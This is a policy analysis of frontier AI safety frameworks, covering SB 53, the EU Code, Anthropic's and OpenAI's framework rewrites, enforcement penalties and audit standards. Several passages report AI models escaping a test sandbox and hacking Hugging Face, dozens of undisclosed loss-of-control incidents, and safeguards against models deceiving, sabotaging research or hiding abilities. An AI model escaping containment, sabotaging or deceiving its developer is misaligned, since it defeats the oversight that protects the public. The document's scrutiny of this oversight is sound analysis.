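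That may be right, but Anthropic first activated the safeguards for this level in the same month. A security engineer asked to protect the weights would have considered the change substantial. Under SB 53, a company that classified such an amendment as immaterial would not have to explain it.

The Code demands more of a signatory, which must keep its framework at least at the state of the art and include with each update a changelog giving the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that its own adherence has declined. A serious incident or near miss could provide such grounds. The assessment must cover both adequacy and adherence, including any departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

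A signatory can still raise a threshold, but the Code prevents some kinds of weakening. A signatory can't drop one of the Code's four specified risks, replace a good test with an outdated one, or change its criteria so that it can proceed with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. For other changes, the AI Office can examine the justification and ask for evidence, although it may receive the new text only after the signatory has adopted it.

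The state-of-the-art rule could also become less demanding if leading companies weakened the same commitment together. The Code's definition includes research as well as industry practice, so officials could still point to better methods outside the companies. That would be harder if the commitment concerned something only developers do, such as pausing a training run.

### Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy

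Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The table lists the main commitments that Anthropic removed or weakened. It is based on the policy, the company's announcement and the analysis by Williams and Freund.

| Earlier versions | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| An implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | A promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them | If one company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace |
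| Security against theft by states at a future capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry | Very hard for one company to achieve alone |
| Safeguards specified two capability levels ahead | Safeguards specified for the next level only | Specific lists for future levels are "overly rigid" |
| A threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, with a written case that risks were acceptable | Only a higher threshold, with no commitment to write the case | Thresholds in general had proved more ambiguous than expected |
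| Radiological and nuclear risks | Not covered | None given |

The promise to pause had always been conditional. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this permission to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nevertheless took the promise as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct them.

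In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk and explains why the company is continuing to develop and deploy its models. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It added a risk category for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and it kept its existing safeguards.

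Anthropic argues persuasively that parts of its old policy had stopped working. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer showed that risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either, because knowing the theory is not enough to make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If the policy had kept relying on the quick tests, an auditor could have checked plenty and still had very little reason to be confident that risk was low.

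Williams and Freund also fault the old thresholds for giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, since crossing could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They were initially critical of the rewrite but concluded that acknowledging real constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not keep.

Obsolete tests are a reason to replace the tests, but they do not explain why Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. When the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The case for dropping the promise rests mainly on competition. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by PC Gamer). Any developer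 could make that argument at almost any time, and an auditor with access to only one company would struggle to test it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding comparable transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as to get board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

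Anthropic removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher in version 3.0 of its framework, two weeks after reporting that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it had not avoided the subject. The published documents do not show whether Anthropic dropped the threshold because it was poorly defined or because its next model would probably cross it. An auditor could check when staff first proposed the change and what test results they had at the time.

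SB 53 would not have prevented any of this. The act did not apply to the policy, because Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance. If it had applied, Anthropic would probably have satisfied the rule on modifications, since it published the new text and a long explanation by the day the policy took effect. The only doubtful point is that Anthropic did not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks. Under the act, a company can still abandon its commitments openly, although doing so quietly is harder, as Anthropic had argued.

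The Code would have constrained Anthropic somewhat more. As a signatory, Anthropic could not remove nuclear risks from the framework it gives the AI Office. It would also have to show that its remaining criteria kept risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI began changing its practices before it had finished rewriting the document that describes them. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. But the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not specify the safeguards.

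On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced a rewrite of the framework and several immediate changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for deployment and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many Astra and cybersecurity projects also remained paused until they could meet a stricter security standard.

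The new monitoring requirement is unusually specific. Automated classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. Constantin reported that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, and had applied it since 7 August whenever Astra used tools. An auditor could check each of these statements against system logs.

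Axios reported only additions to OpenAI's framework, so this rewrite began very differently from Anthropic's. OpenAI also had a strong reason to revise the framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and it gave little guidance at the level Astra had reached. According to Axios, the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not only a reaction to the break-in.

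But OpenAI was now choosing safeguards for Astra when it already knew how much delay each one might cause. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle the choice of safeguards before a company has a valuable model waiting for release. The same problem will apply to any thresholds OpenAI changes in the new framework. If it raises the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, readers will reasonably ask whether it learned something about the risk or wanted fewer restrictions on Astra's successors.

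OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Until a company codifies such practices, an auditor has to decide whether a statement like this is a rule, a plan or a recommendation to the industry.

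SB 53 is unclear on whether OpenAI had to update its legal framework in August. The duty to publish applies when a company modifies its framework, but OpenAI changed its practices. OpenAI could argue that the framework's general promise of "appropriate" mitigations already covered the new monitoring. A regulator could reply that the act defines a framework as documented protocols, so a mandatory new protocol for controlling dangerous models is a modification wherever the company writes it down. The second argument fits the act's purpose better, but the first is closer to how companies treat their published documents.

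OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework may matter more here. In it, OpenAI commits to keeping the document up to date with its policies and procedures for complying with SB 53 and the Code. It also commits to recording material updates in a changelog, with justifications, and publishing them within 30 days. An auditor could therefore ask whether the August changes should have appeared in the changelog without first resolving what the act means by a modification. Material updates go to a board committee "for oversight", but the framework does not require the committee's approval.

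A dispute over staffing shows how little outsiders can verify during such a change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose updates, but readers could not tell from this how many people still worked on preparedness or what they did. Personnel records and interviews could show both.

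### Which version applies to an earlier decision?

An auditor should normally apply the version of the framework in force when the company made the decision under review. Applying a later version could unfairly fault the company for missing a requirement it had not yet adopted, or wrongly excuse a breach of a rule it has since removed.

Anthropic's late evaluation in 2024 shows why the second point matters. The company finished its tests three days late, then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the short deadline encouraged rushed work. The delay was trivial, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests. But an auditor who applied the new version of the framework to the old tests would have found them almost three months early.

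A single model release can also span several versions of a framework. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so a model could start training under one, be tested under another and be released under a third. The auditor would then have to match each step to the version in force at the time. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing its old versions, with marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions. It also commits to publishing each new version by the date it takes effect, a stricter deadline than SB 53 sets.

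SB 53 creates a harder problem by giving companies 30 days to publish a changed framework. Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate, and a trial on 2 March finds that its new model multiplies the rate by 2.4. On 3 March, the company changes the threshold to a tripling. It releases the model on 10 March without further safeguards and publishes the new framework, with a justification, on 2 April.

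The company would argue that it complied with the framework it had adopted on 3 March and published the change on time. The act supports this reading, because it sets the publication deadline after the modification, which implies that a change can take effect before it is published. Against this, the act requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, and on 10 March the public could read only the old one. If companies could rely on unpublished changes, nobody outside the company could know on the day of a release which promises were in force. The text allows both readings. In Europe, the company would have to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, which in this example might be the day of the release.

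An auditor can report the facts usefully without resolving the legal question. The auditor can establish when the company adopted the change, who approved it, and whether the approvers had seen the trial result, and then report that the release complied with the threshold adopted on 3 March and would have failed the one the company replaced a week earlier.

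## What happens when a developer breaks its own framework

If a court decided that the published threshold still applied on 10 March, the company in that example would have broken its own framework. That would violate California's SB 53, and the state's Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General would not have to show that the model hurt anyone, or even that it was dangerous.

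### What California can punish

In the act as legislators passed it in September 2025, which AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer faces a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement of a kind the act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a customer or rival company that discovers a breach can only report it.

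The list has gaps. The act requires developers to review their frameworks every year, but skipping the review is not one of the four items, so the Attorney General would have to show that the developer promised a review in its framework. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section covers only large ones.

The act also does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a company promises outside biologists four weeks of access to every new model but gives them only three weeks with each of six models. The Attorney General could allege six violations and seek up to $6 million, at the cap of $1 million each, while the company could argue that it made one mistake and repeated it. A continuing lapse is even harder to count. If a company switched off promised monitoring for 90 days, a court could find one violation or ninety,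 so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million.

The Attorney General needs the company's records to prove any of this. SB 53 does not provide for inspectors or give officials a right to examine models, so the state has to rely on its general investigative powers, such as subpoenas.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

The act bans every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents the act requires, so a statement in a blog post or an executive's interview could also be a violation.

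A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a head of safety tells a newspaper that the biologists had their four weeks, relying on a project log that later proves wrong, the defence probably protects the company. If she believed it but had not checked a log that showed three weeks, she made the statement in good faith, but it was arguably not reasonable.

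This exception covers only statements, and the act has no equivalent for the duty to comply. A company that gives the biologists three weeks because their laboratory flooded has still broken its framework, though the court could set a very small penalty. The company can avoid a second violation by describing the lapse accurately in its transparency report, but the Attorney General could then use that report as evidence of the first.

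### Employees who report a breach

Outsiders can rarely detect a breach, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. The act prohibits a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate it. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

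The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues over a retaliatory firing, for example, must first show that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

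California's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests clearly qualifies. An engineer on a product team who notices that the tests ended a week early probably does not, and a contractor who is not an employee does not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had wanted.

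Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of state law to the authorities, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees it does not cover. Breaking a framework now violates state law, so the product engineer could report the missing week under section 1102.5, and "illusion" is too strong for reports of this kind. SB 53's narrow definition does more harm when no rule has been broken. If the same engineer believes that a threshold is dangerously high but the company is complying with its framework, she has no violation to report. Only a covered employee could raise that danger with the Attorney General under SB 53's protection.

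The list of people to whom an employee can safely speak does not include auditors. If a tester told an outside auditor that her team had skipped an evaluation, any protection would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the auditor's contract with the company.

Illinois will also protect covered employees who disclose violations and require an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Levi and colleagues. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the act. That directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

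### Penalties in the other regimes

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Governor Hochul's office announced the same amounts for New York when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

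In Europe, Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider infringed the act intentionally or negligently. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider that refuses access to a model or gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

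Breaking a Safety and Security Framework does not in itself infringe the EU's AI Act, whereas in California breaking a framework is itself a violation. A signatory that breaks its framework has stopped following the Code, so it can no longer rely on the Code to show that it complies with the act. The breach is evidence of a violation, but to impose a fine for the underlying conduct, the Commission would still have to show that the company failed in one of its duties under the act, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Commission can also act against a company that followed its framework if the framework was too weak.

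| Regime | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026; a year later for older models |

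Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, about $128,000 a minute, the company would take in enough to cover California's maximum penalty in about eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeated violation in Illinois in about 23.

The maximum European fine depends on the developer's turnover in the year before the fine is imposed. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the Commission could fine Anthropic up to about $1.5 billion in 2027, or about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The maximum for a fine imposed in 2026 would be much lower. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of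 2025 was $1.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would put the maximum near $170 million.

The Commission must set fines in proportion to the infringement, so the maximum is unlikely for a first offence. Its only known enforcement so far is the AI Office's requests for information in August 2026, and it had apparently not fined any provider of a general-purpose model by early December. Companies can, however, be fined for giving misleading answers to those requests.

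### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore violating California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

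The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards once a model reached High for cybersecurity, and found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that internal experts agreed. The company also said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

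OpenAI had already made this defence in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards were always necessary. It explained what it had meant and promised clearer wording in a future version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

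Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts were using the model, so this result does not prove that it could work alone, but it weakens the claim that the model lacked the relevant ability.

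According to the card, OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework requires when the risk from internal use is high enough. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI had therefore come close to admitting the breach.

SB 53 does not specify who should benefit when a framework is ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is a good argument for doing so here, since the company chose the wording and could have corrected it before the release. But a framework is not a contract, and courts are reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI's public note would help it claim good faith if the Attorney General treated its statement of confidence as misleading, but the separate duty to comply with the framework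 has no good-faith exception.

It was also unclear in February whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 requires. It was the natural candidate, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. If it was not that document, OpenAI would have needed to show which other published framework applied. By July the position had changed, and Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. A company can thus exclude a disputed promise from its legal duty to comply by publishing a different document to satisfy the law.

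The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation into the February allegation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public as of early December 2026.

### Why critics say SB 53 missed the July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California told journalists that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act's four definitions of a critical safety incident largely explain why.

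Loss of control most clearly describes what happened in July, but it counts only if it causes death or injury, and the intrusion is not known to have hurt anyone. The definitions covering access to weights and catastrophic harm do not fit the incident either, for similar reasons.

That leaves deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which is not obviously a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. The state could still have concluded that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the episode did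 not show enough additional catastrophic risk. The second conclusion is harder to accept, because the models had shown that they could break out of containment and attack another company without instructions.

SB 53 may still apply to the intrusion because it requires a developer to comply with its framework whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework was in force in July. If the company failed to carry out a security measure it had promised there, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though OpenAI had no incident to report. But it would be hard to find a promise specific enough to show that OpenAI had broken it. A promise to restrict outgoing connections by default, for example, does not guarantee that no model will get around the restriction.

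Senator Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished. Pho reported that by September Wiener was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047. Singer and colleagues, who generally defend SB 53, wrote in November that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

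### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the intrusion in September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

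The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still be part of the argument. A plaintiff can show that a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that the defendant broke another statute, and a broken framework would qualify. But the state is not seeking SB 53's own penalty, judging by the remedies listed in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

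The allegations nevertheless resemble the conduct that SB 53 prohibits. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua reported that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27. If none of the undisclosed incidents caused injury or met the test for deception, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report them.

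OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had worked transparently to understand and fix it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

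Bonta does not explain in the complaint's opening pages why he chose the older statutes, but they have advantages for him. He does not have to fit the intrusion into SB 53's definitions or identify a statement in a framework that OpenAI failed to follow. He can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 200 violations by each of the two defendants would come to $1 million. If a court counted every customer who saw a misleading assurance as a separate violation, the total could be far larger.

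The suit also shows how hard it is for the state to obtain evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The European Commission could fine a provider for an incomplete answer to a formal request without first proving that the provider's models were unsafe.

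Private groups are trying to use the same law. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy organisations had prepared a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. Because the complaint is about adequacy, the groups do not need to show that a company departed from its framework if they can persuade a court that the whole enterprise is unfair to the public. That is a very ambitious claim, and private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property.

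### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

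Despite this opposition, New York completed its law in 2026 and Illinois passed one. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the serious threats are an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law overrides state law. Either could remove the duty to comply with a framework along with the rest of SB 53. A general consumer law like the one Bonta used against OpenAI would be more likely to survive, depending on how Congress worded the override.

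Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that chose this option and broke the federal rule would still violate SB 53.

### The cost of a precise promise

In California, the company that missed its four-week promise has broken the law, while one that promised "appropriate" access and gave three days probably has not. The first company can reduce its legal risk by deleting the number from its framework, without making its models safer.

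SB 53 sets a low floor. As Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described it, a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it as needed. His point was that violating such a plan is especially embarrassing, but the low floor also gives a cautious lawyer reason to prefer a plan that is hard to violate. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's critics had a case only because the Preparedness Framework linked particular safeguards to a particular threshold. By the time OpenAI released the model, before the Midas Project made its accusation, it had promised to clarify the wording in a way that required less of it. The framework it published for SB 53 in May does not use the High category. Both decisions are what one would expect from a company that had noticed which sentences could put it in violation, though OpenAI may have had other reasons, since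 it says it had always intended the narrower meaning.

Fines probably worry companies less than the other consequences of breaking a promise. If a developer expected to miss its four-week promise once a year, and the state detected every lapse and imposed the full fine, it would pay $1 million a year. A company of Anthropic's size could easily pay that. It would have more reason to fear a subpoena, a court order or months of bad publicity, and a precise promise makes all of these more likely because it gives investigators something definite to prove. Higher fines would therefore encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

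The act softens the problem slightly. Penalties depend on severity, so the Attorney General could ignore a test that ended a day late or ask for a token sum. A company could also write exceptions into its commitments, for example by promising four weeks of testing or, failing that, a public explanation within ten days. That would protect it from liability if a flooded laboratory interrupted testing, and an auditor would still have two things to check. The act also limits how vague a framework can be, because a document that fails to describe an approach to each of the act's ten elements is not a "compliant document", and publishing it is itself punishable.

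Pressure from customers, investors and other developers may give companies a reason to stay above that limit. Companies published detailed commitments before any law required them, partly to earn trust, and a precise framework is still easier to defend in public than an evasive one. Nolan reported that in July experts used OpenAI's written definition of its Critical threshold to press the company on whether its models had crossed it. But Johnston pointed out that part of the definition was open to dispute, because it refers to software flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws in the July intrusion were severe enough.

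This pressure works less well when companies weaken their promises at about the same time. KQED, citing the Future of Life Institute's latest index, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. A customer who wants firmer commitments on pausing would have difficulty finding a leading developer that offers them.

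The Code's duty to justify is a better answer to vague wording. A signatory that writes "appropriate testing" must still explain to the AI Office why its testing is appropriate, and it risks a fine if the explanation misleads officials. But this exchange is private, so the company can give officials a precise account while the public, and anyone who audits only the published document, sees the vague one.

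Regulators could also tell companies how much detail they expect. California's officials could publish guidance on how they think a framework should describe thresholds or outside testing to comply. The guidance would not bind a court, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim that its brief description was adequate. New York's new AI office could go further, because it can make rules. If it required frameworks to state the minimum length of outside testing, deleting the four-week figure would become a violation as well.

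## Whether a self-written framework can serve as audit criteria

Professional standards require auditors to check that their criteria are usable before they accept the work. If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, an auditor may therefore have to object before the audit begins.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants worldwide, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the main international standard for auditing anything other than financial accounts. Auditors used it for the first audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026). American accountants have their own standards with a similar test for audit criteria, so an AI developer that hires a large accounting firm will probably face one of the two tests.

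### Five tests

Under the standard, suitable criteria must pass five tests:

- **Relevance:** they produce information that helps the people relying on the audit to make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions.
- **Reliability:** they lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- **Neutrality:** they produce information that is free from bias.
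- **Understandability:** they produce information that its intended readers can understand.

The standard also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, published by New Zealand's External Reporting Board, gives the example of a health regulator that asks hospitals what percentage of patients received "an appropriate care package within 7 days" of discharge. The guidance finds this criterion unsuitable as it stands because the regulator has not defined "appropriate", "care package" or "discharge", or explained how to count the seven days. Many sentences in safety frameworks are less specific than this criterion.

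How closely an auditor examines criteria depends partly on who wrote them. Auditors can presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The same presumption covers relevant criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process. Criteria that a company develops for itself get no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report. The XRB guidance tells auditors to be particularly careful about the neutrality of such criteria because of the "inherent risk of management bias".

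In SB 53, California's legislators prescribed ten topics for a framework to cover and left the developer to write the commitments. The legal presumption therefore fits an audit of presence, in which the auditor compares the framework with the statutory list. It does not fit an audit of adherence, in which the criteria are the developer's own commitments, although a developer might argue that it does because SB 53 orders the developer to comply with its framework.

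ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, has a test for whether a law is specific enough to serve as criteria on its own. The auditor asks whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both be "properly prepared" under it. SB 53 seems to fail this test, because a one-sentence description of thresholds and a page of figures might both comply. In such cases, ICAEW recommends that management write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it applied the law and why, and that the auditor's opinion refer to both the law and this document. A safety framework serves much the same purpose, but it then has to pass the five tests itself.

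If the criteria are unsuitable, the auditor must ask for changes and, if the company does not make them, decline the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor every year, according to the law firm Cooley, but that requirement does not oblige any particular firm to accept the work. A firm working under ISAE 3000 could therefore refuse until the developer had clarified its framework. The developer might then look for a less demanding firm.

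### How the legal requirements affect each test

The table applies the tests to two frameworks that meet the legal requirements and go no further.

| Test | Framework that satisfies SB 53 | Framework that satisfies the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Covers catastrophic risk, but may leave out the thresholds readers need | Must contain thresholds and the reasons for them |
| Completeness | Must address ten topics, for a narrow set of harms | Must cover most steps from testing to release, for a wider set of harms |
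| Reliability | Left almost entirely to the developer | Measurable thresholds and rules on testing, but many "appropriate" measures |
| Neutrality | Left to the developer | Developer sets the criteria but must justify them to the AI Office |
| Understandability | Public, but with no standard of clarity | Full text for officials, and perhaps only a summary for the public |

A required list of contents helps most with completeness, because a developer has to cover subjects it would rather not discuss, such as its internal use of unreleased models. It also helps a little with neutrality, since neutral criteria should cover unfavourable matters as well as favourable ones.

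But a framework can cover every topic and still omit facts that readers would want. The XRB guidance describes a telecoms manufacturer whose sustainability report does not mention that its phone masts are under investigation for harming people's health. Criteria that permit this omission are unlikely to be complete. The same problem could arise if a developer copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident into its framework. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently fell outside that definition, so an auditor could report that the company had handled every "critical safety incident" as promised without mentioning the break-in. The criteria would be complete for the statute's purposes, but not for a customer deciding whether to trust the company.

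The reliability of an audit depends on how the framework is worded. California's law has little effect on that wording, but the Code has more. If a signatory sets a measurable threshold, two auditors with the same test results should agree on whether a model crossed it. They could still disagree about whether a safety margin is "appropriate", as in the earlier biological trial.

Neutrality is the hardest test for a self-written framework, because the company that chooses the threshold also bears the expense of any safeguards or delay that follow from crossing it. Under the XRB guidance, criteria are not neutral if a company changes them arbitrarily from one period to the next to remove negative aspects of its performance. The company in the earlier example, which raised its threshold the day after its model failed, might satisfy SB 53 by publishing a justification, but an auditor applying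 ISAE 3000 would also have to assess whether that justification was sound.

The guidance accepts that companies with new reporting processes will revise their criteria fairly often, provided they have a reasonable basis for the changes and explain them. Anthropic could fairly defend replacing biological tests that its models had outgrown on these grounds. Companies need stronger reasons for changes as reporting matures.

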